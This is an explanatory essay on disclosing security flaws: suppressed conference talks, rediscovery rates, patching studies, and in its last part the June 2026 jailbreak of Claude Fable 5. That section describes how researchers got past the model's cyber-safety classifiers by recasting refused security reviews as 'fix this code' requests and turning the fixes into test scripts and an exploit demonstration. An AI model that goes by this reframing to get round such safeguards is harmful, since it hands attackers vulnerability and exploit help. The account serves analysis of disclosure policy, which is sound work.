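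The statement may have backfired. Nightmare Eclipse wrote that other researchers had since got in touch and that some had shared vulnerabilities of their own. In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response team, and described his dismissal and a lawsuit (Burnel, 2026, *Windows Zero-Days*). Another exploit, for Microsoft's antivirus software Defender, appeared the same month (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*). A further exploit, reported on 13 November, gives an attacker the highest level of access to a Windows machine (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*). Naceri could publish without a conference's acceptance or an employer's approval, so Microsoft had little to use against him except the law.

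### Waiting for a fix

In 2009, Barnaby Jack planned to show at Black Hat how to make a cash machine pay out its money. His employer, Juniper Networks, cancelled the talk about a month beforehand because the machine's manufacturer had not yet dealt with the problem.

Jack, who by then worked for IOActive, gave the talk at Black Hat on 28 July 2010. He made two machines, from the manufacturers Triton and Tranax, spit out banknotes on stage. He opened the Triton machine with a key that anyone could buy and loaded his software from a USB stick. He broke into the Tranax machine through its remote management feature. Triton had released an update in November 2009 that stopped its machines from running unauthorised software, so the delay protected owners who had installed it. The delay also gave Jack another year to look for flaws, and he returned with two machines and a remote attack instead of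 the one machine he had planned to bring in 2009.

Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, was due to speak at TakeDownCon in Dallas on 18 May 2011 about flaws he had found in Siemens controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories and power plants. Siemens and the Department of Homeland Security asked him to hold back the talk, and he agreed, partly because a workaround proposed by Siemens did not work. The concern was reasonable, because a year earlier researchers had discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges through Siemens controllers.

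In June Siemens released an update for the S7-1200, one of the affected controllers. Beresford spoke at Black Hat in early August, eleven weeks after he cancelled. He also described flaws in the older S7-300, including a password built into the device, so during the delay Siemens had fixed only some of the flaws he presented.

Researchers may delay a release even when there is no vulnerability to patch. In January 2012 Don Weber of the security company InGuardians withdrew the planned release of a tool for testing smart electricity meters at ShmooCon, a hacker conference in Washington, saying he wanted to work with the vendor. He also said the talk disclosed no vulnerabilities. *Research Threats* suggests that the vendor may have agreed to become a client, but this is a guess, based on a source who said InGuardians had contacted the vendor only weeks after the conference called for submissions.

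None of these speakers seems to have had a set date to wait for. Any delay that ended did so with an event that someone else largely controlled.

| Talk | What the speaker was waiting for | Who controlled it | When the talk took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| HID access cards, 2007 | Nothing. IOActive withdrew. | IOActive, under pressure from HID | Not at that event |
| Cash machines, 2009 | A fix | The manufacturer, and Juniper as employer | A year later, from a new employer |
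| Siemens controllers, 2011 | A fix that worked | Siemens, though Beresford could have stopped waiting | Eleven weeks later |
| Tor, 2014 | Approval for release | Carnegie Mellon and the SEI | Apparently never |
| Blue Coat, 2015 | An agreement to share the findings | Rigo's employer and Blue Coat | Months later |
| Xerox printers, 2021 | An end to "pending legal action" | Unclear | About seven weeks later |
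| Digilock, 2024 | Withdrawal of the letter | Digilock | Two days later |

Black Hat's yearly schedule partly made up for the lack of fixed dates. Jack and Beresford both spoke at its next summer conference, as the manufacturers could have expected. Beresford had chosen to wait, so he could have spoken without a fix if Siemens had taken too long. Volynkin would have had to defy his employer to give his talk, as Michael Lynn did in 2005, because Carnegie Mellon's lawyers had not yet approved it and did not say when they might.

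## What happened to the information afterwards

Stopping a talk protects people only if the information stays out of attackers' hands and someone uses the delay to fix the flaw. The table shows whether both conditions were met in eight of the cases so far, with time counted from the cancellation or the first legal step. "Not known" means that the accounts of the case do not mention misuse, though it may still have occurred.

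| Case | How long the content stayed private | How it came out | Did a fix come first? | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2005 | No time at all | Lynn gave the talk, and a draft of the slides leaked | For the bug, yes. For the technique, no. | None by 2009 |
| Boston, 2008 | No time at all | Attendees already had the slides, and the MBTA filed the students' report in open court | No | Only the MBTA's claim that someone rode on the students' test tickets |
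| Mifare, 2008 | About three months | The court allowed the paper | Not for many customers | Not known |
| Cash machines, 2009 | A year | Jack's own talk | Yes, for Triton's machines | Not known |
| Siemens, 2011 | Eleven weeks | Beresford's own talk | Partly | Not known |
| Volkswagen, 2013 | Two years, and one sentence for good | Agreement with Volkswagen | Partly, and not for the cipher | Thefts before the paper existed, by unknown means |
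| Tor, 2014 | About a week | The Tor Project worked out the attack | At about the same time | The attack ran on real users, and police obtained some results |
| FireEye, 2015 | The flaws, no time. The product details, indefinitely. | Wilhelm's talk and an approved report | Yes | Not known |

The content stayed private for months or years when the speakers withheld it, whether by choice or under an order. It got out immediately in the Cisco and Boston cases, where the conferences had printed the slides or copied them to disc before anyone objected.

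The Boston order kept very little information secret. The encryption on the CharlieCard had been in the news for five months, since The Boston Globe's *T card has security flaw, says researcher* (2008) reported that Karsten Nohl and two colleagues had cracked it. An MBTA spokeswoman told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Not so smart cards easily hacked* (2008), that she did not recall those reports. But the students never released their software for cracking the keys of similar cards and copying them, even after the order ended, and The Tech reported that it never went online.

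A court order also has no effect on people outside the case who already have the information. *Research Threats* records an extreme example from 2024, when the Rhysida ransomware group stole data from the city of Columbus, Ohio. A local researcher, Connor Goodwolf, told a television station what the stolen files contained. The city sued Goodwolf and got a restraining order against further discussion of the data, which the criminals still had.

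### Working out a flaw from its announcement

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky of IOActive announced that a flaw existed but tried to keep its details secret. Nobody was trying to stop his talk, so the case shows how long such details stay secret once the flaw's existence is public.

The flaw was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNS servers store the answers they receive for reuse. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker gets a server to store a false answer, which can send everyone who relies on that server to a fake website. Kaminsky announced the flaw on 8 July, when patches came out. He asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days, so that companies had time to secure their servers, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. He planned to explain everything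 at Black Hat on 6 August.

The details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days. Halvar Flake, who ran the reverse-engineering company Zynamics, published a guess on his blog. Matasano Security, which Kaminsky had briefed in advance, then confirmed it in a post that began "The cat is out of the bag", as BetaNews reported in *Details on DNS flaw inadvertently leaked; researcher says patch now*. In a mailing-list post, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (2008), natron judged that Flake had come close but had mostly restated known problems, and that Matasano supplied the missing part.

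Matasano removed its post quickly, but others had already copied it. Zetter reported in *Details of DNS Flaw Leaked* (2008) that HD Moore, the creator of the attack-testing tool Metasploit, expected a working exploit by the end of the next day. Kaminsky told administrators, "Patch. Today. Now. Yes, stay late." He gave his talk as planned.

Matasano's Thomas Ptacek apologised to Kaminsky, but Flake did not. In Nichols (2008), *Major DNS flaw revealed*, Flake argued that the case for silence rested on the assumption that criminals could not work out the flaw themselves, and that silence gave people only "a warm and fuzzy feeling". The first point is fair, since Flake had nearly worked it out in under two weeks, but an embargo can be useful without stopping every attacker. Until 21 July, an attacker had to do what Flake did and then find the part he had missed. After that, anyone who could write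 an exploit could start from Matasano's explanation. Patches were already available, so each day of silence gave administrators more time to install them.

The announcement probably helped Flake a good deal. Kaminsky had found a new way to use an old kind of attack, so an expert familiar with earlier attacks could start from those. A conference programme gives similar clues, and a legal threat suggests that the attack works. Hints can also help defenders. In the Tor case, the developers found the attack after the speakers gave them a few hints about data packets.

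Describing a flaw but withholding the exploit, as Lynn did in the Cisco case, seems to delay professional attackers by only weeks. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined exploits from a private group of professional developers. After finding a vulnerability, the developers took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. They finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month and nearly a third within a week. Less skilled attackers would take longer.

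### The Boston fare system fifteen years later

In 2021 Matty Harris, a high-school student near Boston, read about the 2008 case on Wikipedia and told his friend Zack Bertocchi about it. They decided to repeat the MIT students' work, and Scott Campbell and Noah Gibson joined them. They had assumed that the MBTA had fixed the system, but Harris said in GBH's *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides* (2023) that it worked in much the same way as it had 15 years earlier.

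The main weakness was that each CharlieCard still stored its own balance. The teenagers copied a card's data, added a little money at a machine and copied the data again to see what had changed. To write their own balance, they had to work out the checksum, as the MIT students had done for the ticket. After hours of testing cards at stations, they could set a balance of up to about $300. They got further with the CharlieCard than the MIT students, who in 2008 had forged tickets but had only theoretical ideas about the card.

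Baxter and Bray reported that the MIT students had advised the MBTA in 2008 to keep a central record of balances. Such a record would make a forged balance on a card much less useful.

Cost is a likely reason why the weakness lasted. The Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor put the estimated cost of replacing the fare system at $960.2 million. In 2008 the MBTA told the court that it needed five months to fix the ticket. Even if that was enough time, a five-month ban could not have protected the card, which took far longer to replace than a court would have barred the three students from speaking.

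The 2008 slides were also still in use in 2023. *Boston Infinite Money Glitch*, the teenagers' DEF CON talk that year by Harris, Bertocchi and colleagues, lists them first in its references, although the court order had been meant to keep them from the public. The references also include the Mifare Classic Offline Cracker, a free program of the kind NXP feared when it tried to stop the Dutch paper in 2008. They do not show whether the program relied on that paper or on other work, such as Nohl's.

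In 2023, the MBTA instead worked with the students, who demonstrated their tools at the same conference where it had stopped their predecessors from speaking. Campbell credited the change to the MBTA's new chief information security officer, Scott Margolis, and said he was "extremely nice to us". In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the MBTA now tells researchers how to report flaws and promises to work with them on fixes.

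The 2008 lawsuit still made researchers cautious. According to Harris, the MBTA's record led Bobby Rauch to hire a lawyer before publishing his work on cloning CharlieCards in December 2022. The teenagers were less worried, partly because they thought the MIT case had set a legal precedent that protected them. It protected them less than they believed, because the judge's reading of the statute was only provisional. They were safer mainly because the MBTA had changed its approach.

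In 2008 Nohl predicted that if the lawsuit succeeded, hackers would keep hacking but stop warning companies. The suit failed, and the researchers who later studied Boston's cards again did talk to the MBTA. There is little sign that criminals exploited the cards on a large scale in the meantime. Harris thought few people had bothered because it was such a pain, but he had no data on fraud.

### Does publication speed up repairs or attacks?

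The two bodies of research on this question compare flaws that became public in different ways, but neither covers stopped talks. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2006) combines records from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and SecurityFocus, a site that collected vulnerability reports, to measure how quickly vendors released patches under different disclosure policies. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

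The 137 percent is presumably an increase in the rate of patching, which would make a vendor with a publicly known flaw about 2.4 times as likely to release a patch in any given week as one whose flaw was still private. It cannot be an increase in the chance of ever getting a patch if that chance was already above 42 percent, because the new chance would exceed 100 percent.

A patch that arrives 29 days sooner does not necessarily make customers safer. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a flaw reported privately, but 31 days if a researcher published it immediately. With immediate publication, customers are exposed for 31 days to anyone who has read the announcement. With coordinated disclosure, they are exposed for 60 days, but only to attackers who found the flaw independently. Which is worse depends on how many such attackers there are.

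The study also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because the centre had better contacts with them or because its analysis helped them. So a researcher who reports through a coordinator may get some of the faster response that publication brings without exposing the flaw.

Not all the evidence suggests that publicity speeds up patching. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the group's data for 2001 to 2003 as a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unpatched over time. It contrasted the curve with the popular belief that publicity pressures vendors. However, differences in the severity of flaws and the type of vendor can hide an effect in a simple plot, and the study's estimates account for both. Researchers may also be more likely to publish when a vendor is slow, which would make publicity look less effective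 than it is.

Deadlines can affect the quality of a patch as well as its speed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a theoretical model in which a public body chooses how long to protect a vendor from disclosure and the vendor decides how to respond. If a deadline makes a vendor rush out a poor patch, some of the benefit is lost. Even a coordinated patch can fall short. The fix for Kaminsky's DNS flaw had well-known shortcomings that might still allow cache poisoning, according to *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008).

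*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The difference was larger when many other flaws came out at the same time, possibly because attackers take advantage of busy security staff.

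The total volume of attacks was the same under both kinds of disclosure, but full disclosure moved attacks earlier in a flaw's life. This supports delaying publication when a patch is coming, because more machines will be patched by the time attacks start. It is much weaker support for a delay when no patch is coming, such as a five-month publication ban concerning a fare system that kept the same design for 15 years.

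### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

Delay is less useful if attackers are likely to find the flaw on their own. If the chance that someone else finds it in a year is r, the chance that nobody does is 1 − r. Over t years, the chance that nobody finds it is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times, assuming the rate stays constant. The chance of rediscovery by time t is therefore:

P(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^t

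For 90 days, t is 90/365, or about 0.25.

Two studies from 2017 estimated r. Ablon and Bogart had access to more than 200 exploits that a private group had gathered between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws that were still secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They found that 12.7 percent were rediscovered, meaning that two different parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version, quoted in Schneier (2017), *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave an overall rate of 15 to 20 percent. Herr, Schneier and Morris lowered their figures after finding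 that some duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice.

| Data | Yearly rate | Formula, 90 days | Formula, five years | What the study observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.76% | 1.5% | 26% | 0.87% in 90 days, half in about five years |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% | 2.8% | 44% | 9.5% in three months |
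| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 5.9% | 71% | 20.2% in three months |

For Chrome and Android, the formula gives less than a third of the 90-day rate that Herr and colleagues observed. More than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so the rate was far from constant. Some of these flaws were probably easy to find. Researchers also watch each other's work, so a string of discoveries in one product can lead others to look there, much as Kaminsky's announcement did. For a 90-day disclosure deadline, the observed figures are a better guide than the formula.

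The five-year figures for Chrome and Android are extrapolations. People rarely report a flaw once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only between the first report and the patch. Their data don't cover flaws that stay unpatched for years, the situation a long ban creates. They also think they missed some duplicates. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one discoverer of Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw that two groups found within days of each other.

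The two studies disagree less over long periods than their headline rates suggest. Ablon and Bogart also estimated, using a model with a constant risk of discovery, that flaws in their collection stay secret for 6.9 years on average. That implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 percent, or 1 − e^(−1/6.9), close to the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found. It also fits Ablon and Bogart's finding that half the flaws were public after about five years. Their 5.76 percent is lower, probably because it is the median of very uneven years and because the total it was measured against included exploits of unknown status. The match between 13.5 and 12.7 percent may be partly luck, since the studies measured different things.

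The studies do differ over 90 days. Ablon and Bogart found that less than 1 percent of flaws were rediscovered in that time, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws found by professional exploit developers, who look for ones that will stay secret, while Chrome and Android attract many researchers who earn rewards for reporting bugs. The flaws behind stopped talks could resemble either group. Lynn said Cisco had found his router bug two weeks before he did. Nohl's group and the Dutch researchers both broke the Mifare chip. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as a flaw's type and the system it affects predict how long it stays secret. They found no statistically significant predictors, possibly because their sample of 127 exploits was too small.

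All these rates come from before anyone could use AI models to find flaws on a large scale. Ablon and Bogart's data end in March 2016 and Herr and colleagues' in 2017. Anthropic's report of 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects shows how much the number of flaws being found has changed, but not how often two searchers find the same one.

There is good reason to expect more overlap in the flaws that different people find. Herr and colleagues noted that when a search tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it too. Ablon and Bogart similarly noted that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if many researchers hunt for them in the same way. People who search the same code with the same few AI models are likely to be hunting in the same way. But software may contain so many flaws that searchers mostly find different ones. Vendors can also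 use the models, and when a vendor rediscovers a flaw, it usually patches it.

If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula would give 16 percent for 90 days and 97 percent for five years. A 90-day embargo would still usually keep the flaw secret, but a five-year ban almost certainly would not.

### The talks that stayed stopped

Almost all of this evidence comes from information that eventually became public. Like *Research Threats*, the table at the start of this section leaves out cases that nobody made public, such as when an employer refuses permission and the employee never mentions it, so the table probably makes suppression look less effective than it is.

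The patching studies have a similar gap, because they cover only flaws that had reached a public database or a coordinator. Ablon and Bogart's collection is the exception. About 40 percent of its exploits had become public over 14 years, but more than half were still unknown to the public when they studied it. They estimated that a quarter would stay secret for more than nine and a half years. So flaws can stay secret for years, at least when the people who know about them have a financial reason not to disclose them.

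Misuse is even harder to count. Attackers have no reason to say where they learned a method, and victims may never find out. When an attack does follow a talk, it is hard to know whether it would have happened anyway. The short list of known misuse in the table is therefore only weak evidence either that the talks were harmless or that stopping them prevented anything.

Keeping vulnerabilities secret may have led to harm that nobody recorded. One respondent to the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had kept a vulnerability secret for a decade. The formula gives a 45 percent chance that someone else would find such a flaw within ten years at Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate, and a 77 percent chance at the rate implied by the average vulnerability lifetime they report. These figures don't cover whether the second finder would have reported the flaw or used it.

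## A jailbreak report that took a model offline: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon researchers found a way past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone until 1 July. The government announced no restriction on the researchers. In the disputes over Cisco's routers and Boston's fare cards, by contrast, a company or public agency tried to keep a finding from the public while the flawed product stayed in use.

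### The model and its filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

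The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a possible cyberattack in a user's request or in the model's answer. When they find any, they block the answer, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. It calls these harmless but blocked requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user could therefore get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous, and Anthropic said this happened in June.

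Anthropic had also said at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Its own staff, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful tasks.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic promptly about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At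 least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. A follow-up letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and required a government licence before the company could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

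The government seems to have intended the order to take the model offline. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Amodei said the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

### What the researchers did

Amazon would not confirm in June that it had tested the model. Public descriptions of Amazon's report come mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability-disclosure expert who also commented on Microsoft's dispute with Nightmare Eclipse. Anthropic had privately given her a copy and asked for her opinion.

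In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

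An attacker could still make some use of this. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, as Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'*. Someone could therefore submit another organisation's code and compare it with the fixed version to see where the flaw was. A script that tests a patch may also contain much of what an exploit needs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that further work could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack.

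Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also described the paper's contents to the Wall Street Journal, although Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. He said Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", as GeekWire reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of things Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development. On a plain reading of that list, the researchers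 got at least one output that the classifiers should have blocked.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic replied that the output gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same ones. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

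This is good evidence about the report but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used known or planted flaws, which several models could be expected to find, so the comparison doesn't show what "fix this code" would have brought out of Fable 5 on harder code, where Mythos is supposed to be better than the rest. According to thezvi, the best argument for the government's side is that a bear getting out of its cage is a problem even if it only eats two flowers. The blogger thought that nothing had escaped here, and suggested testing this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that weaker models could not. The test would be whether people using Fable 5 and this technique did better than people using the other models. Anthropic's account of its tests mentions no such experiment.

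Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 people had signed it by 15 June. They wrote that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They added that Fable 5's filter had been so strict that people in the field joked about it on launch day. Moussouris signed the letter, but the other signatories had not read the paper. The letter is therefore useful evidence of what other models could do at the time, which the signatories knew from their daily work, but weak evidence of what Amazon had found.

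The administration may have cared more about the model behind the filter than about the report's contents. An official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the model itself was the concern, even a weak bypass would have been alarming, and showing that GPT-5.5 could do the same things would not have eased that concern.

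### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei declined the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it had campaigned for the government to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate such a weapon could be anything but serious.

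Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand. But the two sides disagree less about the central fact than their tone suggests. Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the order came, and publicly argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The accounts disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source described a 90-minute ultimatum with no explanation. Both may be true if the ultimatum followed the earlier talks, but then Anthropic must have had some idea before 1 p.m. of what the government wanted. A source close to the company also said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and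 heard no objection. Thezvi thought the government was badly wrong about the facts, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down while it argued its case.

Everyone who described the episode had some stake in it. Anthropic had the most to lose, because it had filed to sell shares to the public and its best product was offline. The administration had been disputing military use of Anthropic's models with the company for months, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. He denied that any of this had influenced the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, doubted that security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

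Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but she did have a settled view of export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure. She then spent years in a US expert group that negotiated exemptions for defenders. This experience gave her a reason to dislike the Fable 5 order, but it also made her one of the better-qualified people to judge it. Kahn cites an Axios source who said that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made things worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the paper accurately, and thezvi had seen nobody claim that she misdescribed it.

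Amazon's motives are the hardest to work out. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so deliberately attacking the company would have been expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, but an anonymous source told thezvi that it had. A Wired reporter said that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. If officials did ask, Amazon had some reason to report a result, even a minor one.

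### The new filter and what it cost

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in the report.

Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many.

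Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an indirect measure of the change. Mercor, which runs AI benchmarks, tested Fable 5 on software tasks in June and again after the model's return. The share of tasks that Fable 5 solved on the first attempt fell by about 10 percentage points to 54.8 percent, still well above the 45.3 percent for Opus 4.8.

| Type of task | June release | After the return |
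|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the records of a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Professional-services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor blamed the new classifier. This is plausible, because performance fell most on debugging and Anthropic had warned about that. But Mercor compared two releases and could not turn the classifier on and off in the same model, and a benchmark score does not measure how often users were wrongly blocked.

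Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix, at least for this one technique, but Mercor's results support her second prediction. Fable 5 had become worse at finding and fixing bugs, which takes up much of defenders' time.

The public also seems to have gained little protection in return. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing special, blocking it made almost no difference to them. The classifier's main benefit was helping persuade the government to lift the controls.

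Some of the disruption was temporary. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks privately, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale of jailbreak severity.

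### How this differed from a blocked talk

Court orders in the earlier cases restricted only a few people. The Boston order silenced three students, while passengers went on using their fare cards. The Fable 5 order did not stop Amazon's researchers from speaking, but it took the model away from users everywhere. Customers were the first affected, whereas a company that wants to bury a finding usually hopes they won't notice.

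Anthropic also took the position that researchers usually take in these disputes. Cisco had pages of Lynn's work cut from the conference proceedings, while Anthropic gave the report to an outsider and argued publicly that it was harmless. In the Boston case, the students' lawyer told the judge that almost everything in the talk was already known. Anthropic made the same argument in 2026, but the government was not convinced.

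Few outsiders could check who was right. Within days of the Cisco and Boston disputes, the slides were widely available online, and independent experts could judge how dangerous they were. The Amazon report reached only officials and a handful of others, and Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. If Moussouris was right, publishing the report in June would have carried little risk, because the flaws in it were known or planted and she had already made the crucial prompt public. The open letter's signatories and the officials' defenders could then have argued about the evidence itself.

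There was almost no time for coordinated disclosure. Amazon told Anthropic first, but the government knew by 11 June, two days after the release. Anthropic then had hours to respond instead of the usual 90 days, and it later took more than two weeks to resolve the problem with officials.

No court reviewed the order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Congress had not designed the export laws for models that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Security experts had also fought export controls on code in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption. The cryptographer Adam Back protested by printing encryption code on T-shirts and labelling them as munitions. Anthropic negotiated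 instead of suing, much as Lynn settled with Cisco in 2005, so the First Amendment question again went unresolved.

When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. No statute required such approval. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Under such policymaking, neither researchers nor companies can tell in advance which finding will set off another shutdown.

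### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who usually publishes jailbreaks, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after it came out on 9 June by getting around its safety layer, SecurityWeek reported. At the end of the month, Anthropic's view was that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had been minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

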